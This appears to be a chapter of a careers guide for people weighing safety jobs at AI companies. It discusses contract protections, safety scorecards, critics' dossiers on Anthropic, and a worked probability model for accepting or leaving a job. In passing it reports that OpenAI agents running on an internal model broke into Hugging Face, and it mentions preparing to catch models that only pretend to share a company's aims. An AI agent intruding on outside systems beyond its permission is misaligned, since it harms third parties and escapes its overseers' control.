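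Even a signed description of the role gives limited protection, because most American employees work "at will", meaning that either side can end the job at any time for almost any lawful reason. A term gives more protection if the company loses money by breaking it. For example, an applicant could ask to keep their full signing bonus if the company moves them off safety work within two years. Agreeing would also be some evidence that the company intends to keep them there, since the term costs it little unless it moves them. But a refusal is weak evidence of carelessness, since a legal department may reject any unusual clause.

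A company may present a non-disparagement clause only when an employee leaves, as OpenAI did. Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but it has ended them and no longer enforces the old ones. Applicants should ask to see the current exit agreement before joining, and ask the company to confirm in writing that departing employees keep their vested shares whether or not they sign anything. They can also check that no clause forbids employees from revealing that the agreement exists.

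Rules on selling shares can also affect a candidate's next job. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about hiring someone with a financial stake in an AI company. A safety researcher who might later want to work for an evaluator needs to know how soon they could sell their shares. Pay that rewards staying can keep people in a job after they have decided they should leave.

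Promises of computing power are the hardest to enforce, as OpenAI's superalignment team discovered. Someone hired to lead a team may be able to get a quarterly compute allocation in writing. A more junior researcher can usually only ask how much the team requested and received last quarter, and the answer doesn't commit the company to anything.

### Joe Carlsmith's agreement on public writing

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character and values of its Claude models. He had published essays on AI for years and worried that the job would restrict what he could say. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he therefore spent a good deal of time settling expectations with the company before he joined.

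They agreed that he would get Anthropic's approval for public writing specifically about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear he was speaking only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications team informally updated on his plans to write about AI.

Applying the agreement to three imaginary essays shows how much it covers.

- An essay arguing that governments should halt the development of superhuman AI would need no approval.
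- An essay arguing that Anthropic had given Claude dangerous values would need approval, because that is Carlsmith's job.
- An essay arguing that Anthropic released a model too early would probably need no approval if he had not worked on the release. But if he knew about the tests only from confidential documents, he could not use them as evidence.

Anthropic can therefore veto what Carlsmith publishes on the subject he will know most about. Such restrictions are common, and a careful company has good reasons for them, such as keeping security details private. Still, outsiders who read an approved essay about Claude's character cannot tell what the company asked him to remove.

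An applicant who wants a similar agreement could make it more precise by naming the person who gives approval, setting a two-week deadline and treating silence as consent. It might also limit the grounds for refusal to confidentiality and security, so that the company can't block an essay for being embarrassing. The two sides should also agree on who decides whether a piece is "about" the employee's work, and whether the restriction continues after the person leaves. Carlsmith doesn't describe any of these details or say whether the agreement is part of his contract.

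His announcement is modest evidence of how much criticism Anthropic would accept. He showed it to the company's communications staff before publishing it. In it he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, argues that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and lists past conduct by Anthropic that he thinks was bad, including the secret non-disparagement agreements. A company that insisted on praise would have objected. But he published it before starting work, when Anthropic had just persuaded him to come and a dispute would have been awkward, so the company might treat later criticism from him differently.

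Anthropic may also have been unusually willing to accommodate Carlsmith because he already had an audience and few people have his background for the job. A recent graduate applying for an engineering post could ask for the same terms but would have less leverage.

Carlsmith does not expect the agreement to remove every pressure, such as social pressure from colleagues, lack of time, and the way readers treat anything an AI company's employee writes about AI. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. To keep leaving possible, he plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably give up his salary and see his Anthropic shares lose value.

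## Weighing the evidence and deciding

Someone with an offer and a deadline can start with other people's judgements, such as scorecards and critics' dossiers. They still have to estimate whether the company keeps its promises when doing so is expensive, and then decide what that estimate means for the job.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it.

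The indicators belong to six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Score in December 2025 | Governance and accountability |
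|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | 1.12 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | 0.98 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

Applicants should look at the numerical scores as well as the letter grades. OpenAI appears to have dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score fell by only 0.03 since the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. Elsewhere in the summer document, the institute still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. xAI's score fell much further, by 0.52, though part of that drop may be because xAI did not answer the survey this time.

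### Where the index can mislead

The institute relies on what companies publish or tell it, and has to assume their official reports are true. It acknowledges that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture", which applicants most want to know about.

OpenAI, for example, came first in risk assessment, partly because it ran a wide range of tests. But it had also disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers recommended that it assess the risks of internal use beforehand. That same month, OpenAI agents running mainly on an internal model broke into Hugging Face. The ranking would have reassured an applicant, but they would have needed the recommendation to know what to ask. No other company disclosed when its outside testing happened, so the others may have been no better.

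The grades also go out of date quickly. On 2 December the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its home page. Those grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's pauses and cancelled release, or Anthropic's admission about its bioweapon filters.

Reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI reflects broad agreement or one or two strong opinions. Giving all six domains equal weight is also a choice, but applicants can test its effect. They could, for example, leave out "information sharing" and "current harms", which mostly covers benchmark results and harm from products. Averaging the letter grades in the other four domains keeps the five companies in the same order, with Anthropic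 at 2.3, OpenAI at 2.0, Google DeepMind at 1.8, Meta at 1.1 and xAI at 0.4.

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, is also a campaigning organization. In *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, a press release for the previous edition, its president attacked American AI companies for lobbying against binding safety standards. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A careful company could still oppose such a ban. Another indicator records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

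These two indicators probably make little difference to the overall score, because they are only two of the ten in "information sharing". If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, going from the worst possible mark to the best on one of them would raise the overall score by 4.3 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07. That could explain why Z.ai, whose chief executive signed the statement, is 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, but not why Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, since both of those companies answered the survey and neither company's leaders signed the statement.

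Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That objection may be fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework after signing an international commitment to produce one.

### Is AI Lab Watch still useful?

For a second opinion, applicants can look at AI Lab Watch (2025), which rates seven companies. Stein-Perlman explained in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) that he started the project alone, without funding or ties to any organisation. He gives seven categories of safety fixed weights, from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. In July 2025 he gave Anthropic 27% overall, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5% and xAI 3%.

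Both scorecards rank Anthropic first, but they differ on second place. Stein-Perlman publishes his weights, so readers can see why he ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI. Nearly three-quarters of Google DeepMind's lead comes from one category, support for safety research, where it scored 56% and OpenAI scored 37%. An applicant who cares more about how openly a company shares information on risks might reverse the order, since OpenAI scored 32% on that and Google DeepMind scored 13%.

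Stein-Perlman endorses "the words more than the numbers" and calls the scores and weights largely judgement calls. He announced a rebuilt version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and described it mostly as a collection of information. One reader there asked what a score of 37% or even 100% would mean.

The site no longer seems to be maintained. According to the Future of Life Institute, its last update was on 15 September 2025, and Stein-Perlman's forum profile now lists it as previous work. The scores are therefore too old to use, but the criteria still make a good list of questions. One criterion is whether a company is preparing to catch models that only pretend to share its aims.

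Two scorecards that agree are also weaker evidence than two independent opinions, because they may share sources. The institute used AI Lab Watch's record of safety research in its own index and took its indicators for safety frameworks from a third organisation, SaferAI. Similarly, a good grade adds little for applicants who have already counted a company's framework and system cards in its favour, because the reviewers read the same documents.

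### Reading a critic's dossier

A critic who focuses on one company can find things that a scorecard misses. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published a long post arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but called Samin's verdict "extremely low-resolution". He asked whether Samin meant untrustworthy compared with other AI companies, with companies in general, or with some other standard. Ngo thought a good critique should state the behaviour it expects and compare the company's conduct with that. He advised readers to treat the post as a compilation of links and mostly discard the story around them.

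Samin replied that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. The two men also argued about how charitable each was being. Ngo's advice is more useful to an applicant, who can follow it by sorting the claims by how easy they are to check.

- Some rest on documents. Samin quotes a promise in Anthropic's October 2023 safety policy to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling", which included managing its finances so that it could afford one. He reports that Anthropic dropped the promise from later versions without announcing it. Anyone can compare the versions.
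- Some rest on named witnesses. An Anthropic co-founder wrote that some old non-disparagement agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, answered that his had explicitly forbidden it.
- Some rest on what people remember of private talks. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 it released a model that did so by its own account. Some employees said there had never been an explicit commitment.
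- Some rest on unnamed sources. Samin claims that Anthropic tried to weaken and then kill SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and did better than its rivals only because of pressure from staff. An Anthropic employee rated those three claims "complicated, false, and false". An outsider can't settle most of this.
- Others are Samin's own inferences, such as that Anthropic is now about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo pointed out that the answer could depend on how each company divides its staff, computing power and executives' time.

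Applicants should read both the original post, whose policy comparisons are the best part of the dossier, and the comments, which include Ngo's criticism, the employee's denials and the reason Samin removed a quotation. He had attributed it to an Anthropic employee, but it was another person's memory of what the employee had said.

An applicant can then supply the standard that Ngo found missing. For example, a company should announce when it weakens a safety promise. By Samin's account, Anthropic failed to do this when it weakened its promise to plan for a pause. It met the standard in February 2026, when it published its reasons for dropping the pause pledge. OpenAI did not meet it when it weakened its promise of computing power for its superalignment team. Someone with offers from two companies can ask both whether they have met this standard, which gives them a common question that the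 word "untrustworthy" does not provide.

Samin published his dossier early enough for applicants to check its case against Anthropic's later conduct. He asked Anthropic's staff whether their leaders would keep a promise if keeping it meant falling behind in the AI race. Three months later, Anthropic gave up its pause pledge and cited its competitors. But in the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk to its business, which a reader of the dossier would hardly have expected.

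Samin also urged readers to ask how likely they would be to see all this evidence if Anthropic's leaders were honest, and how likely if they were not. That is the right question, but the answer should account for how he chose the evidence. He was looking for misconduct, and a determined critic could fill many pages about any large company. The length of a critic's list therefore matters less than whether its worst well-supported item would be surprising at a careful company.

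### One decision worked through

Applicants can combine what they have found by using the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is at a careful company than at a careless one. Nadia, an invented applicant, wants to know whether a company keeps its promises when doing so means giving something up. She starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and has four pieces of evidence.

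1. The company publishes a safety framework. A careless company can do that almost as easily as a careful one, so she uses a ratio of 1.1, which makes the odds 1.1.
2. It once kept a safety promise that lost it real money. She thinks this is three times as likely at a company that keeps costly promises, which raises the odds to 3.3.
3. A former colleague of hers who has worked at the company is critical of it. She uses 0.5, and the odds fall to 1.65.
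4. A second former colleague is critical too. She uses 0.5 again, and the odds fall to 0.825.

To turn odds into a probability, she divides them by themselves plus one:

0.825 ÷ 1.825 = 0.45

Nadia's estimate is now 45%, slightly lower than when she began. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the two critics are independent evidence. When she calls them again, she learns that both are describing the same launch, which went ahead before the safety tests had finished. The second account makes her more confident that this happened, but they describe only one launch. She therefore counts the two critics together as 0.4, instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The odds become 1.1 × 3 × 0.4 = 1.32, and the probability rises to 57%.

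These ratios are Nadia's judgements and don't come from data. The arithmetic can't make them more accurate, but she can use it to see which ones matter. She is least sure of the 3, because keeping the promise also brought the company good publicity.

| Ratio for the promise kept at real cost | Nadia's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 5 | 69% |

Nadia's estimate passes 50% when this ratio is above about 2.3, but ignoring the safety framework completely would lower it only from 57% to 55%. She should therefore spend her remaining time finding out whether the company knew beforehand what it would lose by keeping the promise.

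### Turning the estimate into a choice

The required probability depends on how much good or harm the job would do at each kind of company. Suppose Nadia is a safety researcher, and a friend with the same evidence has an offer to be a product manager at the same company. Each scores the job against their next-best option, using positive numbers if it would do more good and negative numbers if it would do more harm.

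| Job | If the company keeps costly promises | If it does not | Probability needed | Average result at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | +3 | −1 | 25% | +1.3 |
| Product manager | +2 | −4 | 67% | −0.6 |

The probability needed is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible gain and loss, so for the product manager it is 4 ÷ (2 + 4). A product manager helps the company grow, which is harmful if the company is careless. A safety researcher at a careless company may mostly waste time better spent elsewhere. On these figures Nadia should accept and her friend should decline, even though they agree about everything they have learned.

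They would also make the same choices at 45%, so neither needed to find out whether the two critics were describing the same launch. Someone who needed 50% would have good reason to check. Asking for more information is worthwhile only when a possible answer would change the decision. Nadia's friend needs odds of 2 to 1 and has 1.32 to 1, so one more piece of evidence with a ratio of about 1.5 would be enough. A second promise that the company made real sacrifices to keep might provide it. If the company can't point to one, waiting longer is unlikely to help, and the friend should decline.

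The scores in the table are more open to dispute than the probability. Some people think safety researchers mainly make a careless company look respectable. If Nadia agreed, she might change her −1 to −5. She would then need a probability of 63% to accept the job, so she would decline.

A commenter on Samin's post suspected that disagreements about Anthropic are really about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very likely may believe that a product manager at even the most careful company does harm by speeding up AI. Both of that person's scores would then be negative, and no evidence about the company's promises could justify taking the job.

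An applicant whose estimate is well above the probability they need can simply accept. Nadia's estimate is above the probability she needs, but it still leaves a 43% chance that the company does not keep costly promises. She has good reason to accept the job and write down, before she starts, what would make her leave.

### Writing conditions for leaving

Conditions for leaving are a private note, not part of the contract. Samin suggested that Anthropic's employees record in advance what evidence would make them leave. The Anthropic employee who disputed his claims already keeps written "redlines" that would make him quit in protest if crossed, but he did not list them in that discussion, so outsiders can't tell what his staying means.

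A useful condition for leaving describes something that either happens or does not, because people with vague conditions can find a reason to stay through almost anything.

| Too vague | Easier to check |
|---|---|
| The company stops caring about safety | It releases a model that fails a requirement in its own framework and gives no public explanation within 30 days |
| My work stops mattering | Nobody with authority over launches responds to two of my team's reports in a row |
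| The company pushes me off safety work | More than half my time goes to product work for three months |
| People become afraid to speak | The company dismisses or demotes someone for raising a safety concern through an approved channel |

Even the last checkable condition can be disputed. An OpenAI employee who had written it down would have struggled to apply it to the October dismissals, because the company and the three researchers disagree about the reason. Another commenter on Samin's post suggested that staff could leave judgements about their company to someone with less at stake. A new employee could give their conditions to a friend outside the industry and agree to let the friend decide disputed cases, using only what is public or what the employee is free to share.

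Each condition also needs a planned response and a deadline. For instance, Nadia might decide to raise the problem with her manager, then use the formal reporting channel, and resign if nothing has changed after two months. That gives the company a chance to correct a mistake and stops her from postponing the decision indefinitely. She will probably be most tempted to postpone it when some of her shares are about to vest.

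Conditions that depend on a single event can miss a slow decline. Anthropic dropped its firm pause pledge in stages. It first added a footnote in 2024 that allowed it to lower its requirements, and someone used to the footnote might have found the next change less alarming. Once a year, employees can reread what they wrote before joining and ask whether they would accept the job today as a new applicant.

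### Limiting the pull of pay and prestige

A high salary is a legitimate reason to take a job, but it is not evidence that the company is careful. An applicant who wants the money or the famous name may judge the evidence more favorably without noticing. Ngo told his readers that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, so that they could allow for any bias. Applicants should ask anyone who advises them to disclose similar interests. They should also allow for their own bias, since they will soon have shares too if they accept.

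The simplest protection is for applicants to write down their likelihood ratios, and the lowest probability at which they would accept the job, before learning what it pays. If Nadia's estimate rose from 57% before the offer arrived to 75% a day later, and she has learned nothing new about the company except her salary, she should go back to 57%. An applicant who already knows the pay can give the evidence to a friend who doesn't, and ask for the friend's ratios before revealing their own.

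It also helps applicants to imagine the same job and the same evidence at an unknown company that pays no more than they earn now. Those who would turn that job down would be accepting the real one for the pay or the prestige. They may still take it, but they should not tell themselves that the company's safety record persuaded them.
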